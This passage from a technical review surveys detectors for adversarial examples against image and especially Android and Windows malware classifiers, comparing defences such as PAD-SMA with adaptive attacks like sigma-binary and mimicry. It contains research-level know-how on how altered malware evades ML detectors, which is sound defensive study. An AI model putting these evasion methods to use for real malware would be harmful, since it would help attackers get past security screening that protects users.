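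Another approach is to train the detector on attacks that target it, as *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) proposed. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, start with a copy of the classifier and train it to give manipulated images their correct labels. The original classifier stays in use, and the system rejects an image when the copy gives too little support to the original's label. In effect, *g* is an adversarially trained classifier. Adaptive attacks that limited the change to each pixel got past this system 51% to 57% of the time, compared with 97% to 100% for four standard detectors. In one CIFAR-10 test, leaving out the training on adaptive attacks raised the attacks' success rate from 54% to 99.8%.

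Other attacks limited the total distance instead of the change per pixel, and they got past the system about 95% of the time on two of the three datasets. A looser limit may explain part of that gap. Changing every value in a 32-by-32 colour image by 8/255 gives a total distance of about 1.7, and these attacks were allowed 3.0. On the third dataset, which normally has larger images, 3.0 is a tighter limit, and the attack succeeded only 38% of the time. Still, training against one kind of change gave little protection against another.

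*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) tests a detector that measures how far an image's inner-layer activity lies from normal. The study's unusual attacks ruin a picture for human viewers while the classifier still labels it correctly. The detector flagged all of these attacks until the attacker targeted it too, and then the attacker evaded it without becoming less successful.

Batch tests look more promising than they did in 2017. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) compare the features that the classifier extracts from a batch with those of known clean images. Applied to these features, the older statistic detected 91% of batches of 100 manipulated images but only 59% of batches of 20. Their new statistic also measures how spread out the features are and how they respond to noise, and it detected nearly every batch of ten, with changes of 4/255. Zhou and colleagues report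 that it also withstood an adaptive attack. But an alarm doesn't show which image in the batch is manipulated, and a harmless shift in the incoming images can also trigger it.

### Which failures depend on images

The orthogonal attack relies on changing thousands of pixels by tiny amounts in any direction. Yes/no features can't change by tiny amounts, so a step like (0.64, 0.48) has no direct equivalent. Li and colleagues restate all three methods for malware, but the attacker must round the result to yes/no values, which may undo the evasion, and then build a working app. The near-total success rates on images therefore may not carry over to malware.

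Attackers who target images must also keep their changes hard to see, which helps the defender. Some of the 2017 detectors forced attackers to alter MNIST digits enough for people to begin to notice. Malware authors face no such limit, so a detector that only forces them to make larger changes may offer little protection.

Other causes of failure do not depend on pixels. A detector trained on the output of one attack may learn patterns specific to that attack, as the noise-based detectors did with unusually confident images, and an attacker can change those patterns. An attacker can also imitate the features of a particular benign app, just as image attacks copy the scores or inner-layer activity of an ordinary image.

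Malware detectors can be tested as poorly as image detectors. If an adaptive attack on a malware detector fails, the detector may be robust, or the attack may have a badly chosen objective, like the first one Carlini and Wagner tried. Their example suggests finding out why the attack failed before concluding that the detector is robust.

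## Detectors built on statistics, model activations and reconstruction

Many early detectors for adversarial malware came from image research. They assume that a manipulated file differs measurably from ordinary files even when it fools the classifier. The difference might lie in the file's features, in the activity those features cause inside a neural network, or in how well another model can reproduce them.

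### Comparing whole batches of apps

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, looked for the difference in the features themselves. They used a two-sample test, a statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same source. Let *X*₁ be a set of ordinary apps and *X*₂ a set of apps under suspicion. The test measures the gap between them with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

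MMD(*X*₁, *X*₂) = max over *u* of [average of *u*(*x*) over *X*₁ − average of *u*(*x*) over *X*₂]

Here *u* can be any function from a chosen family of smooth functions that turn an app's features into a number. If both sets of apps come from the same source, every such function has roughly the same average on each. With the family Grosse and colleagues chose, one can test this without trying every function, by comparing how similar the apps are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets.

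Even two sets of ordinary apps will differ a little, so the test redraws sets from the data 10,000 times to estimate how large a gap arises by chance. It raises an alarm if chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one less than 5% of the time. About one in twenty batches of ordinary data set off a false alarm, as that cut-off implies.

The test doesn't work on a single file, because the average over one app is just that app's own value. An unmanipulated app with unusual features may lie as far from the rest as a manipulated one. Over many apps, these natural differences tend to cancel out, while changes made by the same attack add up.

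The Android experiments used the Drebin collection of 129,013 apps, with the features reduced to 955. One attack repeatedly changed whichever feature most influenced a neural network's output, and another was designed for decision trees. Each changed about two features per app. A batch of 50 manipulated apps was enough for detection in all 200 repetitions. Two other attacks were easy to spot because they leave fractional values in yes/no features.

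None of these attacks was designed to evade the test, and the researchers did not check that the altered apps still worked. The test also became less reliable when they mixed ordinary inputs into the batch, which is a problem for an app store where most submissions are legitimate. Carlini and Wagner showed that a stronger attack could evade the test on images.

### An extra class for manipulated apps

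Grosse and colleagues added a third class for manipulated files, besides benign and malicious, so that the classifier could judge files one at a time. They trained an ordinary network, attacked it, and then trained a new network on two thirds ordinary apps and one third manipulated ones, with all the manipulated apps in the third class. Accuracy on ordinary Drebin apps fell by only about 0.2 percentage points from 97.7%. They gave no separate false alarm rate for Drebin, but the equivalent network for handwritten digits put about 0.5% of ordinary images in the third class.

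The extra class did not stop an attacker with full access to the new network. Against the original network, the attack had succeeded on more than 99.9% of apps by changing an average of 2.3 features. Against the new one, it succeeded about as often by aiming for the other ordinary label instead of the extra class, though it needed 5.8 changes, which is still a small number. The training did help against a less efficient attack, which had originally changed 6.6 features and no longer worked even with 90 changes.

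Attackers without access to the network had to train a substitute on the same data, then try their manipulated apps on the real network. When the substitute had no extra class, the real network mislabelled only 0.8% of these apps and put 98.6% in the extra class. When the substitute also had an extra class, the real network mislabelled 35.8% and put 47.1% in the extra class. It labelled the rest correctly. The 98.6% therefore applies to attackers who don't know about the extra class, and knowing about it made the attack far more successful.

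These percentages may not describe disguised malware well. The researchers manipulated benign apps as well as malicious ones, and about 96% of the apps in the collection are benign. If they attacked the test apps in the same proportions, most of the attacks made a harmless app look malicious, which few developers would want to do.

### Similarity to known apps

*Automated Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2017) presented KuafuDet, an Android system that also judges apps one at a time. It was built to defend against poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a classifier's training data, so its results are only indirect evidence about files altered after training.

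KuafuDet's camouflage detector starts with the apps that the classifier places farthest from its decision boundary, as clear examples of benign and malicious software. It then measures how closely other apps resemble them. One measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of features two apps share by the number that at least one of them has. Two apps with 40 features each, 30 of them in common, score 30/50, or 0.6. The system treats apps within a chosen range of similarity as possible camouflaged malware, relabels them and retrains the classifier.

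Chen and colleagues collected 252,900 apps, trained on 16,000 of them and tested on 4,000. Without an attack, one version of the classifier missed 4.9% of malicious apps. The strongest simulated attacker, who could manipulate nearly all the training features, raised this rate to 62.6%, and the camouflage detector reduced it to 12.6%. The detector improved two other types of classifier by similar amounts. If half the test apps were malicious, as in the training data, the reported accuracy implies that the first version also wrongly flagged about 9% of benign apps under this attack, with or without the detector.

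The attacker knew the classifier's training features but did not try to get past the similarity check. Chen and colleagues argued that the best way to do so would require solving an open mathematical problem, though an attacker needs only a method that works.

### Activity inside the classifier

Kernel density estimation also measures resemblance, but inside the neural network. Each layer of a network turns its input into a new list of numbers, called its activations, and the activations of the last hidden layer determine the label. A manipulated malicious app may fall on the benign side of the boundary but in a region with few real benign apps.

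Let *a*(*x*) be the activations of the last hidden layer for an app *x*. The detector compares them with those of *N* ordinary training apps that have the label the classifier gave *x*:

density(*x*) = (1/*N*) Σ exp(−‖*a*(*x*) − *a*(*x*ᵢ)‖² / σ²)

A nearby training app adds almost 1 to the sum and a distant one almost 0. The parameter σ sets how quickly the contribution falls with distance. If the density is too low, the detector flags the app. The detector needs no manipulated examples for training, so it doesn't depend on guessing which attack will be used.

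Local intrinsic dimensionality, another idea from image research, looks at how the distances to an input's neighbours are spread out. If *r*₁ to *r*ₖ are the distances from *x* to its *k* nearest neighbours, the usual estimate is

LID(*x*) = −1 / [(1/*k*) Σ ln(*r*ᵢ/*r*ₖ)]

Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a value of about 1.7. Four at distances 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 12.5, because a large empty space separates *x* from its nearest neighbour. Manipulated images tended to have higher values than ordinary ones. This result only weakly supports using the method on malware, since a sparse list of yes/no features has a very different geometry from an image.

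The third method feeds the activations into a second neural network. In *DLA*, Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) recorded the activations of all of a classifier's dense layers, those in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer before. They did this for ordinary inputs and for manipulated inputs that had fooled the classifier, then trained an "alarm" network to tell the two apart. They recommended a separate alarm network for each known attack, with a human expert to examine whatever set off an alarm. They tested the method on images, film reviews and speech. After trying an adaptive attack on the image versions, they concluded that the method was hard to bypass, but later attacks by Bryniarski and colleagues showed that it was not.

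In their work on PAD, Li and colleagues tested kernel density, DLA and the extra class on Android malware. They used a version of the Drebin dataset with 5,560 malicious and 42,333 benign apps, and kept the 10,000 most common features. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of ordinary validation apps. Without the detectors, the underlying classifiers wrongly flagged 0.45% to 0.58% of benign apps.

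The table gives accuracy on malicious Drebin apps. The attackers did not know about the detectors. MaxMA runs three search methods and keeps the most damaging result, while SMA chooses the most damaging of the three methods at every step. The mimicry attacker makes the malicious app resemble one or more benign apps, trying each in turn, and uses a version that fools the classifier.

| Attack | Kernel density | DLA | Extra class |
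|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| MaxMA | 96.5% | 96.8% | 29.6% |
| SMA | 32.1% | 27.8% | 31.2% |
| Mimicry, one benign model | 56.6% | 55.8% | 58.2% |
| Mimicry, 10 benign models | 20.9% | 20.9% | 23.6% |
| Mimicry, 30 benign models | 10.6% | 10.6% | 12.8% |

Kernel density and DLA stopped MaxMA almost completely, so testing with that attack alone would have made both look excellent. But MaxMA makes large changes that leave an app very different from ordinary ones. Three other attacks, which stop as soon as they fool the classifier, got past kernel density, DLA and the extra class within 20 rounds of changes. Li and colleagues point out that DLA and the extra class had trained on heavily altered MaxMA samples, while kernel density reacts mainly to large shifts in activations. All three detectors therefore had little evidence of an attack when only a few features changed.

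The mimicry result is more worrying for a defender because the attacker needs only the classifier's answers, not knowledge of its internal workings. Having more benign apps to imitate was enough to cut accuracy to about 11%. An app that closely imitates a real benign app will often produce ordinary activations in the network too. This attacker did not need to know about the detectors, and later attackers who did know about them also defeated such detectors on Android features.

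### Simplifying the input and classifying it again

Feature squeezing rests on the idea that an attack may depend on fine detail that an ordinary input can do without. The detector runs the classifier twice, on the original input and on a simplified copy, and flags the input if the two scores differ too much:

|score(*x*) − score(squeezed *x*)| > τ

For images, simplifying can mean blurring the picture or storing its colours less precisely. If a pixel's brightness can take only 16 values instead of 256, for example, 190 and 197 both become 192, so a small manipulation may vanish. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) cites the method as an example of detection, one of its three main families of defence. The method doesn't transfer directly to Drebin, because Drebin's features are already either 0 or 1 and have no finer detail to remove.

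Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied the idea to Windows programs. Their classifier was a recurrent network, which reads its input in order, and its input was the sequence of API calls a program makes while running. Many of these calls do nearly the same job. For example, Windows has two versions of the call that looks up a user's name, which differ only in how they store text. The researchers measured which calls appear in similar contexts and merged the most similar ones, reducing 314 types of call to 157. Their detector, called sequence squeezing, replaces each call with the representative of its group and checks whether the classifier's score changes by more than 0.18, the largest change for any file in the training data.

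They built a second detector from sequences of five consecutive calls that occurred in manipulated programs but never in benign ones. It flags any program that contains at least one of these "adversarial signatures". Real programs make calls in a sensible order, such as opening a network connection before closing it, and calls added by an attacker tend to break that order. They chose five calls because signatures of four wrongly flagged 0.5% of the test files, while signatures of six missed 15% more of the attacks.

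The researchers collected their data by running 500,000 Windows files, half of them malicious, in a sandbox for two minutes each. After they removed malware that tries to detect sandboxes, 36,000 files were left for testing. The attacks only added calls, up to 93 in each stretch of 140. When there was no defence, they succeeded essentially every time. The table shows the share of manipulated malware that each system stopped in conservative mode, where flagged files count as malicious. A file was stopped if the classifier still classified it as malicious or the detector flagged it.

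| Defence | Unaware attacker with access to the classifier | Unaware attacker with a substitute | Adaptive attacker | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence squeezing | 87.0% | 48.6% | 38.8% | 0.99% |
| Adversarial signatures | 75.4% | 75.4% | 11.7% | 0.89% |
| Adversarial training | 48.3% | 12.4% | 11.2% | 0.91% |

Neither detector added many false alarms to the undefended classifier's false positive rate of 0.89%. But the signatures lost most of their effectiveness once the attacker avoided calls that would complete a signature. Sequence squeezing remained more effective, probably because swapping one call for a near equivalent no longer helped. To evade it, the adaptive attacker had to fool the classifier on both the original and the squeezed sequence. The simulated attacker stopped after ten attempts, so one allowed more attempts might have exceeded the 61% success rate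 inferred from the table.

This is one of the few early comparisons of a detector with a hardened classifier at nearly the same false positive rate, and the detector performed better. However, Rosenberg and colleagues used a fairly basic form of adversarial training, with a fixed set of 14,000 manipulated samples. A stronger form might have narrowed the gap.

Sequence squeezing stopped fewer attacks from the attacker who had only a substitute model, which is odd because that attacker knew less. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that manipulations that work on two different networks may be different, perhaps with added calls closer in meaning to the original ones. They left that question for later work, but the result is a reason to test detectors against weaker attackers as well as stronger ones.

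*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) describes a more recent Windows defence that uses similar simplification. The system first runs the classifier ten times with random parts switched off. The more the classifier's answers vary, the more coarsely the system rounds the file's features. For uncertain files, it also mixes in the score of a second model that reads simpler properties, such as how often each byte value occurs. The system always labels a file benign or malicious, and never flags it or requests further analysis. The measure of uncertainty could be used to detect adversarial files, but the paper uses it only to adjust how the system classifies them.

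The evaluation used 800,000 samples from EMBER, a public collection of features from Windows programs. Many of these features are counts and sizes, so rounding them makes sense. The system reduced the average attack success rate from 72.3% to 34.4%, while accuracy on unmanipulated files fell only from 91.4% to 91.0%. Ordinary feature squeezing reduced attack success only to 58.2%. Adversarial training reduced it further than either, to 28.6%, but processed files at about a tenth of the undefended speed. The new system needed 1.76 times as much computation as running without a defence.

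The strongest adaptive attack tested succeeded 31.5% of the time, while one of the standard attacks reached 37.2%. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the standard attack, so a good adaptive attack should succeed at least as often. The lower figure may only mean that the adaptive attack was poorly designed.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from that code. If it trains only on ordinary files, it learns which features usually go together and may do badly on a file with an unusual combination. The detector's score is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the input and the rebuilt version:

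error(*x*) = ‖*x* − rebuilt *x*‖²

Suppose an autoencoder has learned that the eight harmless items added to the hypothetical wallpaper app rarely occur together. It might rebuild each one as 0.1 instead of 1, which adds 8 × 0.9², or about 6.5, to the error. If ordinary apps seldom have an error above 4, the detector flags the app. But if the developer copies eight items that occur together in a popular app, the autoencoder may rebuild them almost perfectly.

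A variational autoencoder is also trained to keep its codes close to a fixed reference distribution, so that the codes of ordinary inputs fill a compact region with few gaps. *Towards Black-box Adversarial Example Detection* (2023), a study of images, explains that this should help because the model pulls the code of a manipulated input towards the codes of ordinary ones, so its reconstruction no longer matches the input and the error rises.

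FD-VAE, which Heng Li and co-authors presented at the Web Conference in 2021, applied variational autoencoders to Android malware. According to the summary in *MalPurifier* (2023), it pairs a neural network classifier with a variational autoencoder that learns to separate the features of benign and malicious apps, and it combines the two results into a final decision. Because the autoencoder's score is used to decide whether the app is malware, an operator who wanted to defer suspicious files would need to keep that score separate.

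A denoising autoencoder learns to recover original inputs from deliberately damaged copies. It could flag a file whose reconstruction differs too much from the original, and a team that included Deqiang Li, PAD's first author, proposed using one to detect manipulated malware. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) later used a denoising autoencoder to harden the classifier instead. The classifier takes the autoencoder's internal representation as input, which should change little when someone tampers with a few features. The framework also uses adversarial training and several networks that vote.

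On Drebin apps, the combined system averaged 98.5% accuracy against 11 attacks by attackers who knew only part of the defence, and 89.1% against nine attacks by attackers who knew all of it. Adversarial training alone failed against three of those nine. The same three attacks, which make only small changes, also got past kernel density, DLA and the extra class.

The system also won a 2019 malware classification challenge organised by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which was closer to real conditions than most laboratory tests. The organisers supplied features from sequences of Windows API calls with the names removed. They did not reveal which test files they had manipulated or how, and they did not know what defences the entrants would use. Even without that knowledge, they got about a quarter of the manipulated files past a version of the winning system, which classified 76.0% of them correctly.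 Li and colleagues attribute the drop from 98.5% to not knowing the attacks in advance, though the change from Android apps to anonymous Windows features probably accounts for some of it.

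## Attacks on Android feature vectors by attackers who know the detector

Kernel density, DLA and the extra class all look for traces of tampering, but none is trained against attackers who try to avoid leaving those traces. Li and colleagues designed PAD (Principled Adversarial Malware Detection) to do this by training the classifier and the adversary detector together against simulated attacks on both. In their tests, PAD held up far better than the simpler detectors. Two years later, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi evaded it almost every time with an attack designed for yes/no features.

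### A detector shaped like a bowl

PAD's adversary detector is an input convex neural network, or ICNN. A function is convex if its value halfway between two points is never higher than the average of its values at those points, which gives its graph the shape of a bowl. An ICNN gets this shape from a restriction on its weights. Each layer computes

*v*ᵢ₊₁ = *s*(*A*ᵢ*v*ᵢ + *B*ᵢ*x* + *b*ᵢ)

where *x* is the app's feature list, *v*ᵢ is the output of the previous layer and *s* is a smooth, upward-curving function. The weights in *A*ᵢ may not be negative, while those in *B*ᵢ can take any value. Convex functions stay convex when a network adds them together or multiplies them by positive numbers, so the final score is convex too.

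The detector first learns to tell real feature lists from scrambled ones, in which at least half the features, chosen at random, are set to their maximum value. Its score then measures how far an app departs from normal data. The defence called ICNN uses only this training and leaves the classifier unchanged. The full defence, PAD-SMA, also trains both the detector and the classifier against attacks.

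The bowl shape is meant to help with that second stage. For every malicious app, the defender has to play the attacker and search for the most damaging change. The search looks for the feature list *x′* that maximises

*J*(*x′*) = *F*(*x′*) − λ · *g*(*x′*)

where *F* is high when the classifier takes the malicious app for a benign one. This is the weighted sum from the attacks on image detectors with the signs reversed. *F* on its own usually has many peaks, and a search that climbs uphill may stop on a low one. The defender then trains against a weak attack without knowing it.

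Let *L* be the most that *F* curves in any direction and *M* the least that *g* curves upwards. If λ*M* is greater than *L*, then *J* = *F* − λ*g* curves downwards everywhere and has only one peak. For example, if *L* = 3 and *M* = 2, then λ = 2 is large enough, since 3 − 4 = −1. With λ = 1, the sum is 3 − 2 = 1, so *J* may still curve upwards in places and have several peaks.

At each step of the search, PAD-SMA applies three attack methods, rounds their results to yes/no values and keeps the result with the highest *J*. The classifier then learns to label the final feature list malicious, and the detector learns to flag it. The search ignores dependencies between features, so it may reach lists that no working app could have. Li and colleagues argue that this only makes the simulated attacker stronger. That is true of the best possible change, but the search only approximates that change.

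### What the convergence theorem guarantees

If the condition on λ holds, the search can't get stuck on a low peak, and the first of PAD's two main theorems says how close it comes to the top. After *T* steps on an app with *d* features,

(*J*(best) − *J*(found)) / (*J*(best) − *J*(original)) ≤ exp(−*r* · *T*/*d*)

The left side is the share of the possible improvement that the search has missed. The number *r* is at most 1 and depends on how strongly *F* and *g* curve.

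PAD uses 10,000 features, and its training searches run for about 50 steps. Even with *r* = 1, the right side is exp(−0.005), or about 0.995, so the theorem guarantees only that the search achieves at least 0.5% of the possible improvement. Guaranteeing 90% would take about 23,000 steps per app. The search may do much better in practice, but the evidence for that would have to come from experiments.

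The condition holds only partly. Li and colleagues measured the curvature of *J* for 100 test apps from each of two datasets. It was strongly negative in some directions, as they had hoped, but close to zero in most, which makes *r* small and weakens the guarantee further. On one dataset some curvature was positive, so *J* could still have more than one peak.

A second theorem shows that the classifier's training converges at a rate proportional to 1/√*N* for *N* rounds, until it reaches a floor set by the quality of the search. But training can converge to a poor model, and neither theorem bounds the share of malicious apps that an attacker can disguise.

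The designers reason that a model trained against a near-optimal attack should also resist weaker ones. This reasoning doesn't extend to attacks stronger than the one used in training. The defender also fixes λ (at 1 in these experiments), while an attacker can choose any value that works.

### How PAD did in its designers' tests

Li and colleagues tested PAD on their version of the Drebin dataset and on Malscan, a collection of 11,583 malicious and 11,613 benign apps from 2011 to 2018. They left out features an attacker can easily change, such as package names. They compared PAD-SMA with a plain neural network, four networks with simpler detectors (kernel density, DLA, ICNN and the extra class, which they call DNN⁺) and two adversarially trained classifiers with no detector. The stronger of those two, AT-MaxMA, trains on the MaxMA attack.

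PAD-SMA raised more false alarms than the plain network even without an attack. On Malscan, its classifier wrongly flagged 8.58% of benign apps, compared with 2.73% for the plain network and 8.84% for AT-MaxMA, but it missed only 0.42% of malware, compared with 1.87% for the plain network. On Drebin, its false positive rate was 2.36%, about five times the plain network's 0.45%. PAD-SMA took the longest of the eight models to train.

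Setting aside more suspicious apps unexpectedly worsened the classifier's results on the remaining ones. On Drebin, the F1 score, which falls with both missed malware and false alarms, dropped from 90.8% when the detector's threshold flagged 1% of validation apps to 79.5% when it flagged 10%. Li and colleagues explain that the detector had learned to give even unmanipulated malware higher scores than benign apps, so it partly acted as a second malware classifier and removed malware that the first would have caught.

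Against unaware attackers, ICNN without the extra training was weak against small changes, like the other simple detectors. On Drebin it stopped 96.6% of malicious apps under MaxMA but only 32.4% under SMA, which makes smaller changes. ICNN had been trained on feature vectors with half their features scrambled, so it often treated apps with only a few changes as normal. Under two other attacks, which started with small changes and made larger ones as they ran, the accuracy of ICNN, kernel density and DLA dipped while the changes were small and then recovered.

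Against mimicry, ICNN stopped 54.9%, 21.0% and 10.0% of malicious Drebin apps when the attacker had 1, 10 and 30 benign apps to imitate, the same as the plain network with no detector. PAD-SMA stopped 94.2%, 84.2% and 81.3%. On both datasets, it also stopped at least 90% under each of seven other attacks in which the attacker was unaware of the detector.

Li and colleagues then gave the attackers full access to both models. The table shows the share of malicious Malscan apps that each defence still caught, either by labelling them malicious or by flagging them. PGD (projected gradient descent) repeatedly makes the changes that help the attacker most. Its ℓ₁ version changes few features at a time, while its ℓ∞ version changes many at once. Iterated MaxMA runs MaxMA five times, starting each run where the last one ended.

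| Adaptive attack | Kernel density | DLA | DNN⁺ | ICNN | AT-MaxMA | PAD-SMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ₁ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 71.7% | 84.9% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 98.1% | 98.6% | 41.1% | 98.1% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Iterated MaxMA | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 47.1% | 83.5% |
| SMA | 0.3% | 8.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 78.4% | 97.5% |
| Orthogonal PGD, ℓ₁ | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | not applicable | 99.7% |
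| Mimicry, one benign model | 49.7% | 53.7% | 47.8% | 49.3% | 82.5% | 83.7% |
| Mimicry, 10 benign models | 17.5% | 18.2% | 11.7% | 17.1% | 60.7% | 59.9% |
| Mimicry, 30 benign models | 7.6% | 6.5% | 2.5% | 7.0% | 52.5% | 53.7% |

The four simpler detectors caught almost nothing under several of these attacks. They scored well against ℓ∞ PGD only because that attack was weak. An attacker with the same knowledge could use ℓ₁ PGD instead and nearly always succeed.

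PAD-SMA's accuracy on Malscan never fell below 83.45% except against mimicry with 10 or 30 benign models, where it did about as well as AT-MaxMA. Repeating MaxMA from new starting points cut AT-MaxMA's accuracy from 61.8% to 47.1%, but PAD-SMA's only from 85.3% to 83.5%. The smaller drop is some evidence that the bowl shape worked as intended, since new starting points should barely help an attacker if there is only one peak to find.

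The orthogonal result is harder to interpret. PAD-SMA caught 99.65% of malicious apps under every orthogonal attack, the same as with no attack. Li and colleagues attribute this to the shape of *J*. But the simpler weighted version of the same attack evaded PAD-SMA with about 15% of apps, so the orthogonal version may have searched badly, like Carlini and Wagner's first attempt on the randomised image detector.

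Giving manipulated malware ten times as much weight in training made PAD-SMA more resistant to mimicry but worse at classifying unmanipulated apps. Its accuracy on Drebin against mimicry with 30 models rose from 74.3% to 85.3%, while its F1 score on unmanipulated apps fell from 90.4% to 78.1%.

### Working apps and antivirus scanners

The same team also applied three of its attacks (SMA, iterated MaxMA and mimicry with 30 benign models) to real apps. It altered 1,098 of the 1,100 malicious Drebin test apps and about 2,790 of the 3,100 from Malscan. Most of the failures were apps with packed code that the editing tool couldn't open.

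Some of the altered apps no longer worked properly. The researchers picked 100 apps at random from each dataset and ran the original and altered versions through an automated test that sends random input. On Drebin, 80 originals passed, as did 65 to 68 altered versions, depending on the attack. On Malscan, 76 originals and 58 to 65 altered versions passed. An altered app passes if its activity matches the original's, but this doesn't confirm that it can still do harm.

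On real apps, as on feature lists, PAD-SMA resisted the two gradient-based attacks well and mimicry less well. The researchers also sent the apps to VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus scanners. PAD-SMA caught fewer of the altered apps than Avira and ESET-NOD32, about as many as Microsoft, and more than McAfee, Symantec and Comodo. Kaspersky caught more of the altered Malscan apps than of the originals, perhaps because repackaging an app can itself look suspicious.

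This comparison is rough. It favours the scanners because the attackers knew PAD-SMA's features and had designed nothing to fool the scanners. The choice of apps also favours the scanners, because a Malscan app counted as malicious only if at least five scanners on VirusTotal had flagged it. However, the comparison favours PAD-SMA by covering only the malware each system caught, which leaves out false positives, and PAD-SMA's false positive rate would probably be too high for a commercial product.

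### The sigma-binary attack

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi suspected that tests like these made defences look stronger than they were. Rounding a gradient attack's results to yes/no values can make the attack fail, and researchers tend to run such attacks for only a few steps and with the same settings against every defence.

The two researchers found that the success of Carlini and Wagner's attack, originally designed for images, depended heavily on how its results were rounded. Against an undefended network, the better of the two usual rounding methods gave a success rate of 49.45%. A new method, which makes the most important changes first and stops once the app evades detection, gave 100%. The usual rounding had therefore made the network look more robust than it was. Against PAD-SMA, the new method raised the attack's success rate from 8.25% to 36.82%.

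Their own attack, called sigma-binary, looks for the smallest set of changes δ that gets past both models:

minimise the number of changed features, subject to *f*(*x* + δ) = benign and *g*(*x* + δ) ≤ τ

A gradient search can't work directly with a count, since a count jumps from one whole number to the next. The attack replaces it with a smooth approximation,

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

in which each term is 0 for an unchanged feature and close to 1 for a changed one, provided that σ is small. The attack also rounds as it goes, so it judges each candidate by whether the yes/no version gets through.

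The experiment used the 3,104 malicious apps in a Malscan test set, again with 10,000 features. Each attack had up to 10,000 steps per app, whereas most attacks in the PAD tests had between 100 and 500. The table shows attack success rates in conservative mode.

| Defence | Unaware, no limit | Adaptive, up to 10 changes | Adaptive, up to 50 changes | Adaptive, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | no detector | 94.75% | 100% | 100% |
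| Kernel density | 91.75% | 93.07% | 100% | 100% |
| DLA | 94.17% | 91.20% | 100% | 100% |
| DNN⁺ | 61.37% | 97.45% | 100% | 100% |
| ICNN | 97.91% | 94.75% | 100% | 100% |
| AT-rFGSM | no detector | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% |
| AT-MaxMA | no detector | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% |
| PAD-SMA | 3.32% | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% |

An attack that didn't account for PAD-SMA's detector fooled its classifier on every app, but the detector flagged 96.68% of those apps, so the attack succeeded only 3.32% of the time. An attack that did account for the detector succeeded 94.56% of the time.

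The simpler detectors barely hindered an adaptive attacker. ICNN's figure for 10 changes is the same as the plain network's, and half the successful attacks on each of these systems needed four changes or fewer.

The earlier estimate of the attack success rate against PAD-SMA was at most 16.55%, excluding mimicry with several models. Much of the rise to 94.56% didn't depend on the new attack. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also reran older attacks with more steps, tuned settings and their own rounding. The ℓ₂ version of PGD then evaded PAD-SMA 79.9% of the time, compared with 4.1% in Li and colleagues' test on the same dataset, and the ℓ∞ version did so 75.5% of the time, compared with less than 1%. The original adaptive tests assumed attackers who knew everything about the defence, but used attacks too weak to exploit that knowledge.

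### Comparison with a classifier that has no detector

PAD-SMA and AT-MaxMA are both adversarially trained, and PAD-SMA also has a detector. A fair comparison must include their false positive rates, which Jafari and Shameli-Sendi measured on unmanipulated apps.

| Defence | False positive rate, deferred mode | Apps left without a verdict | False positive rate, conservative mode |
|---|---|---|---|
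| Kernel density | 3.17% | 3.71% | 5.53% |
| DLA | 2.61% | 5.54% | 4.28% |
| DNN⁺ | 2.23% | 4.98% | 6.22% |
| ICNN | 3.24% | 5.11% | 10.63% |
| PAD-SMA | 7.86% | 4.56% | 10.43% |

AT-MaxMA's false positive rate was 9.61%, and the plain network's was 3.13%.

AT-MaxMA wrongly blocked slightly fewer benign apps than PAD-SMA in conservative mode and was harder to evade with few changes. Attacks with up to 10 changes succeeded 23.32% of the time against AT-MaxMA and 36.34% against PAD-SMA. With up to 50 changes, the rates were 65.17% and 89.79%. Half the successful attacks on AT-MaxMA needed at least 30 changes, compared with at least 13 for PAD-SMA. PAD-SMA did better only when the attacker could make any number of changes, and then by about two percentage points.

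The equivalence between a detector and a hardened classifier makes this the right comparison, and the detector has no overall advantage against adaptive attackers. Which column matters most depends on how freely an attacker can change the app. If the attacker can add material without restriction, both defences fail almost every time. If every change risks breaking the app, AT-MaxMA's lead at low budgets matters more than PAD-SMA's small lead without a limit.

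PAD-SMA resists attacks far better than AT-MaxMA while its detector stays secret. AT-MaxMA has no separate detector, so an attacker who knows its classifier knows the whole defence and can evade it 96.62% of the time. An attacker who knows PAD-SMA's classifier but not its detector would evade it 3.32% of the time. In deferred mode, PAD-SMA also has a lower false positive rate than AT-MaxMA, if someone can examine the 4.56% of apps that it sets aside.

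Either defence would block more benign apps for each malicious one in an app store than in Malscan, where half the apps are malicious. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 submitted apps are malicious. At the measured rates, PAD-SMA in conservative mode would block about 99 malicious apps and 94 benign ones, while the plain network would block about 98 malicious apps and 28 benign ones.

### Attackers with less knowledge, and newer apps

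The 94.56% applies to an attacker who fully knows both models, but *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an attacker may need far less knowledge. Its attacker sees only whether the target labels an app benign or malicious. The attacker practises on a substitute classifier trained on different data, and learns a general strategy for choosing which pieces of benign code to add and when to try the result on the target. Across seven Android classifiers and three sets of features, it succeeded 78.8% of the time on average. The seven did not include PAD-SMA, so how well a second model would resist this kind of attacker remains unknown.

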